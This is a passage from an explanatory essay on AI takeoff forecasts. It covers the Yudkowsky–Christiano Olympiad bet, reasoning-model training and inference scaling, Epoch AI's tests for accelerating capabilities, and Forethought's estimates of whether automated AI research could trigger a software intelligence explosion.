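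In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes told Liron that he should not have predicted a "plateau", since language models could keep improving in many ways while staying weak in others. He supposed that their abilities would have surprised him if he had been made to guess beforehand. But he still held that humans build new knowledge on new knowledge in a way that language models do not. Humans invented language, science and the modern economy with no outside help. He said that millions of language models would not do the same if they were left in a sealed box for thousands of years with a virtual world to play in.

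Byrnes applied this argument to the year's AI results in mathematics in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards.) He argued that mathematicians can absorb such a result quickly because it uses concepts they already have, whereas a student needs years to absorb a new field. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in a 72-hour training run, but Byrnes sees nothing comparable in how companies train language models.

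### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on, and in November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at 8 percent, and the chance that one could solve a contest's hardest problem at 4 percent. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 percent or more.

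In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI reasoning model achieved a gold medal score on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the same conditions as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Wei stressed that the method was not specific to mathematics. Google's system also reached gold. Christiano confirmed the result, and a public prediction market on the question resolved to yes. The models missed the sixth problem, the hardest under Christiano's rule, so his more confident prediction held.

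Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16 percent chance and Christiano had given it 8 percent, so the win earned Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which doubles the odds in favor of his view. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 percent for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84. Christiano had also said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. He said he would raise it less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems.

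An AI winning Olympiad gold is good evidence that mathematical ability came sooner than Christiano expected, but weak evidence for a jump. Christiano's argument for continuity applies to crowded, economically important fields, and he pointed out that few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's estimate of 16 percent was not unique to believers in a sudden takeoff either. The public market stood at 58 percent in early 2022 before one trader bet it down to 40, and one commenter thought most deep learning researchers would have gone above 16. Progress toward gold was also fairly gradual, with an AI reaching the silver standard in July 2024. Byrnes discounts the result because companies can train on tens of thousands of published Olympiad problems, which use a limited stock of techniques.

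### Can the view be wrong?

Critics say that a theory compatible with calm until the last moment cannot be proved wrong. Soares raised this objection to his own view in 2022, asking whether he would keep believing alignment was hard as evidence arrived that it was easy. He answered that he was naming in advance the observations he would not count as such evidence, so that nobody could later accuse him of inventing excuses. He admitted that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, because they had already seen most of the warning evidence he expected. Naming the observations in advance is a fair answer to the suspicion of bad faith, but it does not make the theory easier to test.

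Yudkowsky answered that he had offered tests, naming three events he thought much more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. Christiano did not expect two of them before the danger had passed. The third, a four-year doubling of world output, was awkward to bet on because Yudkowsky could win only when the end of the world looked close. Christiano added that worldviews are seldom falsified and more often "modestly undermined". By that standard, useful weaker systems are evidence against Yudkowsky, because Christiano predicted them and Yudkowsky's view only allowed for them.

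Liron similarly challenged Byrnes, asking what an ordinary person does in a year that AI cannot. Byrnes suggested learning on the job, even in a mundane job like packing groceries. He also guessed that a coding agent would do worse than he would in a complicated programming language he had invented and kept off the internet. By July 2026 he said it was tricky to turn his claim into concrete predictions about future models.

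The table lists what would count heavily against each version. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed their own tests, though Soares described his second only as something he hoped to recognise when he saw it. The entries for the book and for Byrnes mostly follow from their arguments.

| Version | Observations that would count against it | Effect of faster AI research in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021–22 | World output doubles in four years before any catastrophe; one training run costs $10 trillion; average programmers earn $10 million a year | Weakens the expectation of little warning; none of the three events has happened |
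| Soares, 2022 | A technical understanding of intelligence that leaves no room for a jump; AI passing important thresholds of ability without one | Little direct effect, but the thresholds may come sooner |
| The 2025 book | Methods tested on weaker AI keep a superintelligence under control | Compatible, with less time to test methods |
| Byrnes, 2025–26 | Language models build new fields on their own discoveries; a brain-like system improves for many years in public view | Weakens the claim that language models are ordinary research tools |

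Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes the mechanism behind the last column, which is that AI progress speeds up as AI becomes more useful for AI research. Its writer had expected progress in 2026 to be somewhat slower than in 2025, but came to expect it to be faster. METR added its assessment of Anthropic in November. This change is the hardest to reconcile with Yudkowsky's original picture because AI that helps with research long before it can do all of it is the kind of useful precursor Christiano predicted.

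Even if language models do discover the brain-like algorithm, Byrnes is not sure it matters, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. But his takeoff would then begin in a world where AI already did much of the research and many people were watching for the next step, rather than in an obscure project that nobody had noticed.

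## Reasoning models and scaling at inference time

Byrnes attributes most of a language model's power to its imitation of human writing. GPT-4 had learned mainly by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, a stage called pre-training, and it normally started answering straight away. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, which had also learned by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, where it can break a problem into steps, catch a mistake and try a different approach.

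*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported results on the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. o1 reached 83 percent when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Running a finished model is called inference, so researchers call this use of extra computation to improve results inference scaling. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the computation spent on thinking and with the computation spent on trial-and-error training.

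### Training on checkable problems

OpenAI kept its method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first built a simpler version, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning:

1. DeepSeek took a pre-trained model and gave it a problem in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. The model wrote 16 solutions, each with its reasoning first and its answer at the end.
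3. A program checked each answer, by comparing it with the known result or running the code against tests. Correct answers earned a reward, as did keeping to the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning.
4. The program subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and all follow the format, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
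5. DeepSeek adjusted the model to make the solutions with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 rounds of training on 32 problems each. DeepSeek never rewarded length, but the solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work and explore alternatives. Part of the gain in accuracy came late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the company added examples of readable reasoning and further training on general tasks.

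Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost only about $1 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of pre-training its base model. The method needs problems of suitable difficulty, because the model learns nothing from a problem when its 16 answers are all right or all wrong.

### What an answer costs

OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024. ARC Prize, which runs a test of unfamiliar puzzles that most people find easy, tried a preview version. Scores on the test had risen only from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7 percent at about $26 a task, and 87.5 percent at about $4,560 a task when it used 172 times more computation. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task to solve the puzzles.

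The extra computation halved the errors but made each answer hundreds of times more expensive than a person's. The preview's scores probably overstate how well the product OpenAI later sold performs. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 41 percent on its low setting and 53 percent on its medium setting, according to The Decoder.

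### Fewer copies of the first human-level systems

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a rapid takeoff assumed that a company could run an enormous number of automated researchers as soon as it had trained one. The philosopher Toby Ord questioned this in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by the research group Forethought in February 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had estimated that a company could run millions of copies of a new model on the chips it had used for training. If each answer needs 100 times more computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

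Ord added that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study these systems, and companies could demonstrate them to world leaders, before they were cheap enough to transform society. Such a delay between expensive and cheap versions of an ability would support the gradual view of takeoff.

If each of Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers needed 100 times as many tokens as he assumed, the same computing capacity would support one million, still thousands of times more than a leading lab employed. The shortage would also ease with time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. Three years of 4.6-fold growth would make up for a hundredfold increase in computation per answer, even if the models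 became no more efficient.

### The limits of reinforcement learning

Another reason several forecasters expected progress to slow was that reasoning training could not keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI had used ten times as much computation for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and announced o3 only a few months after o1. In 2025 Epoch AI pointed out that tenfold increases every few months could continue only until reasoning training used as much computation as the biggest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow no faster than total training computation, about fourfold a year, and reasoning models might improve more slowly too.

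Ord made a more pessimistic calculation that October in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using OpenAI's charts of accuracy on the AIME against computation. Using 100 times more computation per answer raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, so going from 20 to 80 would take about 10,000 times more. In general, ten times more reinforcement learning was worth about as much as three times more computation per answer.

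Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more pre-training computation than the last. From earlier research, Ord estimated that matching one such jump takes about 1,000 times more computation per answer. Matching it by scaling reinforcement learning would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or about a million times more computation. Companies had been able to afford the early growth of reinforcement learning only because they started with so little. If it costs 1 percent as much as pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total cost of training by 9 percent. Once the two cost the same, as xAI had said they did for Grok 4 in July 2025, the same step multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected the other leading companies to get at most one more tenfold increase cheaply.

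The figure of a million is very uncertain. In his February essay, Ord wrote that ten times more computation per answer is often worth between 3 and 10 times more pre-training, so one GPT-sized jump would need between 10,000 and 100 million times more reinforcement learning. Even the low end would be unaffordable once the two costs are equal, so his conclusion about cheap scaling still holds. But he took the slopes from one company's results on one mathematics exam, and they show what happens when a company spends more on a fixed method, not how much results could improve with better methods. Epoch AI had already conceded that better data and algorithms, which might have produced most of the gains so far, could keep reasoning models improving after growth in computation slowed.

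### Training the next model on expensive answers

Reasoning models also gave people reason to expect faster progress. In late 2024, reports from inside the leading labs said pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought only modest gains. o1 improved without a much larger training run, through what Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls a major algorithmic innovation. A company that can make a large improvement by retraining an existing model doesn't have to wait for a new data centre. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that the field was at a "crossover point" because companies were still spending so little on this kind of training.

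The price of a given result was also falling quickly. By December 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* contrasts its efficiency with the roughly $4,500 per task that similar performance on ARC Prize's test had cost a year earlier.

The possibility with the largest consequences for takeoff is that answers requiring a lot of compute can become training data. Ord explains this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle. By the end of training, the network played at roughly the level of a human professional without search, and far above any human with it.

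A company could try the same with language models by training a model to give a reasoning model's answers without the long reasoning, then letting the new model reason at length, and repeating. Ord considered this a possible form of recursive self-improvement that could bring powerful AI sooner. Powerful AI might also arrive more abruptly, because a company could repeat the process many times before releasing anything. He warned that the process might stall early or need years of engineering.

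Companies took the first step almost immediately. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's reasoning. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, followed by a reinforcement learning stage that used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of its pre-training. The non-reasoning version of Grok 3 did so well on the AIME that Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggested xAI had trained it on reasoning models' answers. These cases show that an expensive model's abilities can be passed to another model with little compute. They are weaker evidence for Ord's ladder, where each model has to surpass the one it learned from.

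### Who changed their expectations

ARC Prize made one of the strongest statements, writing that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". Larger models had barely improved on its puzzles over four years, and it concluded that new ideas mattered more than size. It still thought o3 was not AGI, because o3 failed some very easy tasks, and it gave no new date for AGI.

Ord, by contrast, came to expect human-level AI later. In February 2025 he thought inference scaling could either soften its arrival or bring it forward. By October he had concluded that the poor return on reinforcement learning "lengthens timelines", though he did not say by how many years. A revised version of his earlier essay, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, still predicted that the first human-level models would have a smaller impact.

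In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Benjamin Todd estimated that the faster trend since 2024 would lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if it continued, and in one to two if progress accelerated again. These are estimates of timing, while the disagreement over how many copies a company could run is about what would happen afterwards.

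### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

To measure progress over several years, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

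Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published that April, tested this more carefully on four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Acceleration |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Length of task that AI agents finish half the time | Acceleration |
| Mathematics index | Several sets of contest and research-level problems | Acceleration |
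| WeirdML index | Programming tasks with five submissions and no outside tools | One straight line fits best |

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed the line to bend once. The others curved upwards more and more steeply, and the fastest-growing, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date. A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its error over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. They also checked whether removing a few data points changed the ranking.

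Across the three measures that accelerated, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than the others. For takeoff, the shape of the curve matters as much as the speed, because two straight lines describe a single change of pace, whereas a self-reinforcing process might produce a hyperbola. Several of the steeper curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not rule out continuing acceleration.

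It is harder to credit reasoning models with the whole change. Epoch AI noted that companies had started using more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and more computation per answer within the same few months. Progress also sped up among models without reasoning. On Epoch's scores, the best of them gained only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 came out, then 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, nearly as fast as the reasoning models that followed. The April 2024 turning point also came five months before o1. Some of the acceleration therefore looks like recovery from a slow year, helped by larger models such as GPT-4.5 and perhaps by training on reasoning models' answers.

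### Whether the slowdown has come

The slowdown had not come by September 2026, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The best score rose 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at about the same pace over the next 10 months, gaining 12.5 points by the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model had beaten Fable 5 when Epoch collected its data on 1 September, and its score was by then about 2.5 points below the trend line. That gap was within the range Epoch considered normal, and there had been longer waits for a new record in 2024 and 2025. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places.

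Reinforcement learning may still have reached the limit that Ord and Epoch described, but companies publish too little about their training to check. If it has, companies may have found other ways to improve their models. Todd noticed that Anthropic charged about five times more for Claude Mythos, a model from early 2026, than for its predecessor, and took this as a sign that the model was about five times larger. If so, growth in model size had resumed. AI's own contribution to research may also have helped. Either way, Ord's fear that companies could no longer turn more computation into more intelligence looks too pessimistic a year later.

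The ECI's points also depend partly on how Epoch built the scale, so a rise of 14 points a year doesn't literally mean that intelligence is growing more than twice as fast as it would at 6. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where companies can train models most easily because a computer can check the answers. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

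## Estimates of a software intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner roughly estimated r, the returns to software research, at 2, but he credited researchers with gains that came partly from more chips. In 2025 Davidson, by then at Forethought, co-wrote two reports that estimated r more carefully and calculated how much progress would follow.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in March 2025, Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They asked whether AI progress would accelerate even if the company never got more chips. If it did, nobody could count on a shortage of chip factories to slow a takeoff.

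### Why r has to exceed 1

r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or when the researchers have made an equally valuable improvement in quality.

Suppose AI does all the research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling makes the AI workforce only 1.6 times as productive, so the next takes longer. If r is 1.3, each doubling makes it 2.5 times as productive, so the next takes less time.

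In August, Davidson and Tom Houlden built this into a forecast, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). With the number of chips fixed, their equation reduces to:

growth rate of software = k · Lᵖ · S⁻ᵝ

S is the level of software, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and k is a constant. The exponent p is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and research requires experiments as well as thinking. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Once AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S raised to the power p − β. The growth rate rises if p is greater than β, which is the same as r = p/β being greater than 1. Each doubling of software takes 2ᵝ⁻ᵖ times as long as the previous one.

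Forethought assumed that software had recently been doubling every three months, and its median guess was that full automation would make software progress eight times faster. On those numbers, the first doubling after full automation would take 11 days. With p at its median of 0.3, each later doubling would take 9 percent longer than the one before if r is 0.7, and 5 percent less time if r is 1.3.

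| Improvement in software since full automation | r = 0.7: time elapsed | r = 0.7: next doubling | r = 1.3: time elapsed | r = 1.3: next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 11 days | 0 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 times | 176 days | 28 days | 93 days | 7 days |
| 1 million times | 605 days | 68 days | 150 days | 4 days |

When r is below 1, progress slows, but it can slow gradually. In the first case, software would have to improve about ten-million-fold before progress slowed to the pace human researchers had managed. In the second case, doubling times shrink so quickly that software would become infinitely good after about eight months. That is impossible, so Forethought added a ceiling and made r fall by a fixed amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the ceiling.

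### How Forethought estimated r

Estimates of r come from comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the best image-recognition programs of 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computation that equally accurate ones needed in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. After looking at several fields, they concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, so r was probably above 1.

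Forethought's August estimate started from one good dataset and adjusted it for the situation after full automation:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models, which doubles the estimate | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
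| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer find the easy gains that come with each larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without the doubling, the other adjustments would give 0.6, and progress would fade. To reflect its uncertainty, Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, or from a third of its median to three times its median. That range alone gives a 58 percent chance that r is above 1, which is the source of Forethought's "~60%" chance of acceleration.

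Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Of the three, only the language model estimate has a range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21.

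Small differences in r would matter a great deal. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Davidson and people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

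### Three years of progress in one

Forethought needed three more numbers. The first was the initial speed-up, for which it defined automation as replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems, each as able as the person and thinking 30 times faster. The economic model gives a speed-up of about 15, because having 30 times as many researchers in parallel multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

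Surveys were the other main source. Five AI researchers guessed how much such systems would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each cause separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average was 14. Forethought doubled these figures to estimate the speed-up in software alone, because it attributes only half of recent progress to software. It used a median of 8, below most of its estimates, because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

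The second number was how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Forethought assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. That leaves a gap of about four orders of magnitude, or two to six allowing for uncertainty. Human learning is also far from ideal. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, and an expert spends only part of that time studying the relevant subject. Forethought's guesses about such inefficiencies added up to 4 to 14 further orders of magnitude, and it lowered the upper figure to 10 in case it had counted some gains twice.

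| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys, interviews and a simple economic model |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Computer vision data, adjusted by judgement |
| Distance to the limits, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, and guesswork |
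| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumptions about duplicated work and the value of experiments |

Forethought drew values from these ranges many times and ran the model on each set. The software intelligence explosion produced at least three years of progress within one year in 57 percent of runs, and at least ten years in 18 percent. A year of progress here means a recent year's gains from chips and software together. Software supplied half of those gains, so three years of progress from software alone equals six years of past software improvement.

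Ten years of total progress is a stricter standard than the decade of algorithmic progress that Aschenbrenner forecast. In Forethought's model, 30 years of progress in one year is practically impossible without a radically new approach to AI, which Byrnes expects someone to find. The model also gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

The feedback loop has little effect on the one-year results. If software kept its initial speed-up for a year, without accelerating or fading, it would have to improve six times faster than before to produce three years of total progress, and 20 times faster to produce ten. Under Forethought's range for the initial speed-up, the chances of this are 60 percent and 17 percent. The full simulation gives almost the same chances, because runs that accelerate roughly cancel runs that fade. The loop matters more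 over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41 percent chance of three years' progress in four months, about twice the chance at a constant pace.

The headline estimate therefore depends heavily on guesses by a handful of people about a situation none of them had experienced. Asking the same five researchers in a different way nearly tripled their answer. If the true range for the speed-up were half as high, from 1 to 16, there would be a 35 percent chance of three years' progress in one year and no chance of ten years' progress, assuming a constant pace. Forethought says readers should not trust the exact numbers and lets them enter their own in an online version.

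### Too few chips for experiments

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by raising their ratio of compute to researchers by 1 percent, the elasticity is 1. Forethought assumed an elasticity of 1, at which enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of compute. Below 1, extra thinking can raise research input only up to a limit, so a software intelligence explosion would stall however clever the researchers were. If thinking and experiments start with equal weight, infinitely many researchers could raise total research input 16-fold at an elasticity of 0.8, but only double it at 0.5.

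Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got conflicting results. One model suggested that researchers and compute can readily replace each other. The other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, suggested that companies need them in nearly fixed proportions. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if that assumption holds, and that nobody yet knows whether it does.

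Davidson has two answers to the objection. First, better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. Second, software has kept improving even though companies have not been able to run more of the most informative experiments, which are nearly as large as the leading models. Those models have grown as fast as the companies' stock of chips.

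The second answer is a good reason to think progress would not slow just because the supply of chips stopped growing. It is a weaker reason to expect a huge speed-up, because a workforce hundreds of times larger would still have the same few large experiments to learn from. The answer also comes close to the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result. Davidson's case is stronger if researchers can learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments, and Chan and colleagues report that people can already do this to some extent, even from very small scales.

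Past data may not settle the question, and Ho and Whitfill argued in their Epoch AI essay that the debate needs experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects growth rates that help explain why. In recent years, leading labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year, the stock of chips about 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Because all three rose steadily together, either researchers or chips could have caused most of the improvement.

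A lab could measure how research progress depends on labour and compute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents as the labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Training time and coordination

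Even with enough chips, each new model takes time to train, and Chan and colleagues put the longest runs at three months or more. At three months per run, a company gets four generations a year. To improve software a thousandfold in a year, each generation would have to be about 5.6 times better than the last.

Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Forethought ran a version of its model that accounts for the gains used this way, and still found that three years of progress in one year was likely and ten years of progress in one year was unlikely. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run. There is little direct evidence on how far either method can go.

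In 2026 Ord worked out how training time affects the shape of an intelligence explosion. Equations like Forethought's treat improvement as continuous, so software can become infinitely good by a particular date. Real systems improve in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of steps fit into any period. Each step adds a finite improvement, so software can't become infinitely good by any date, however large those improvements are.

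Ord illustrates the exception with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computers double in speed after two years, which makes the AI researchers working on them twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years because the generation time falls to zero. Ord thinks this is very unlikely in practice. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate as automation shortens each generation, settle into a fast but steady exponential when generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

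Ord's argument does not change Forethought's main estimates, because the ceiling in Forethought's model already prevented infinite growth. But it makes historical estimates of r less informative, because a process that accelerates for a while may stop accelerating once its generation time reaches the minimum. Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their generation times.

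Models of this kind also assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make some improvements before they can test others. He adds a variable for the technology used to divide up research and combine the results.

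If that technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, an explosion is slower, and if it improves slowly enough, automation speeds up progress but does not make it keep accelerating. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing at what size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

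### Feedback measured against a threshold

Software is one of the three feedback loops in Davidson's 2023 model. In a separate report, Forethought gave rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, with higher odds for the slower loops: 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with feedback through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI automates all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Ord's objection applies to the infinite growth, but the calculation suggests that a software loop too weak to cause an explosion alone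 could cause one with modest help. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expect the wider economy to drive acceleration, doubted that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than one order of magnitude.

Full automation was still in the future, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a condition that researchers could check while people still do part of the work. They multiply three quantities:

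- The return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both had roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- How much a model's ability rises when algorithms improve. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
- How much research effort rises when models become one point more capable.

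If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. Given the first two values, this requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues used AI engineers' reports of how much faster AI makes them to estimate that AI had raised productivity by about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback was therefore about 60 percent as strong as needed, and it was getting stronger.

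This was the first estimate of how close the industry already was to the threshold, but it is rough. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. The estimated return to research may also be too high. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grew much faster than threefold as a result, and algorithms did not keep up, the true return is below 1. The paper recommends that labs publish how they divide their spending among people, experiments and AI agents, which would allow a better estimate.

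Acceleration could also stay narrow if AI becomes excellent at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but improves little at other work. Progress might stall when AI runs out of things to optimise, since code that already runs at half its maximum speed can only get twice as fast. The METR note still concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration is possible, because the evidence for each of these limits is weak.

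In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli questions treating a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones. If that were right, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

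A software intelligence explosion needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but progress is still limited by the tasks people have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

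Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth into a figure of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff had grown about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, barely enough for a software intelligence explosion. For capability, he used METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. He made an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks, under which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computation, he got returns of 3.45.

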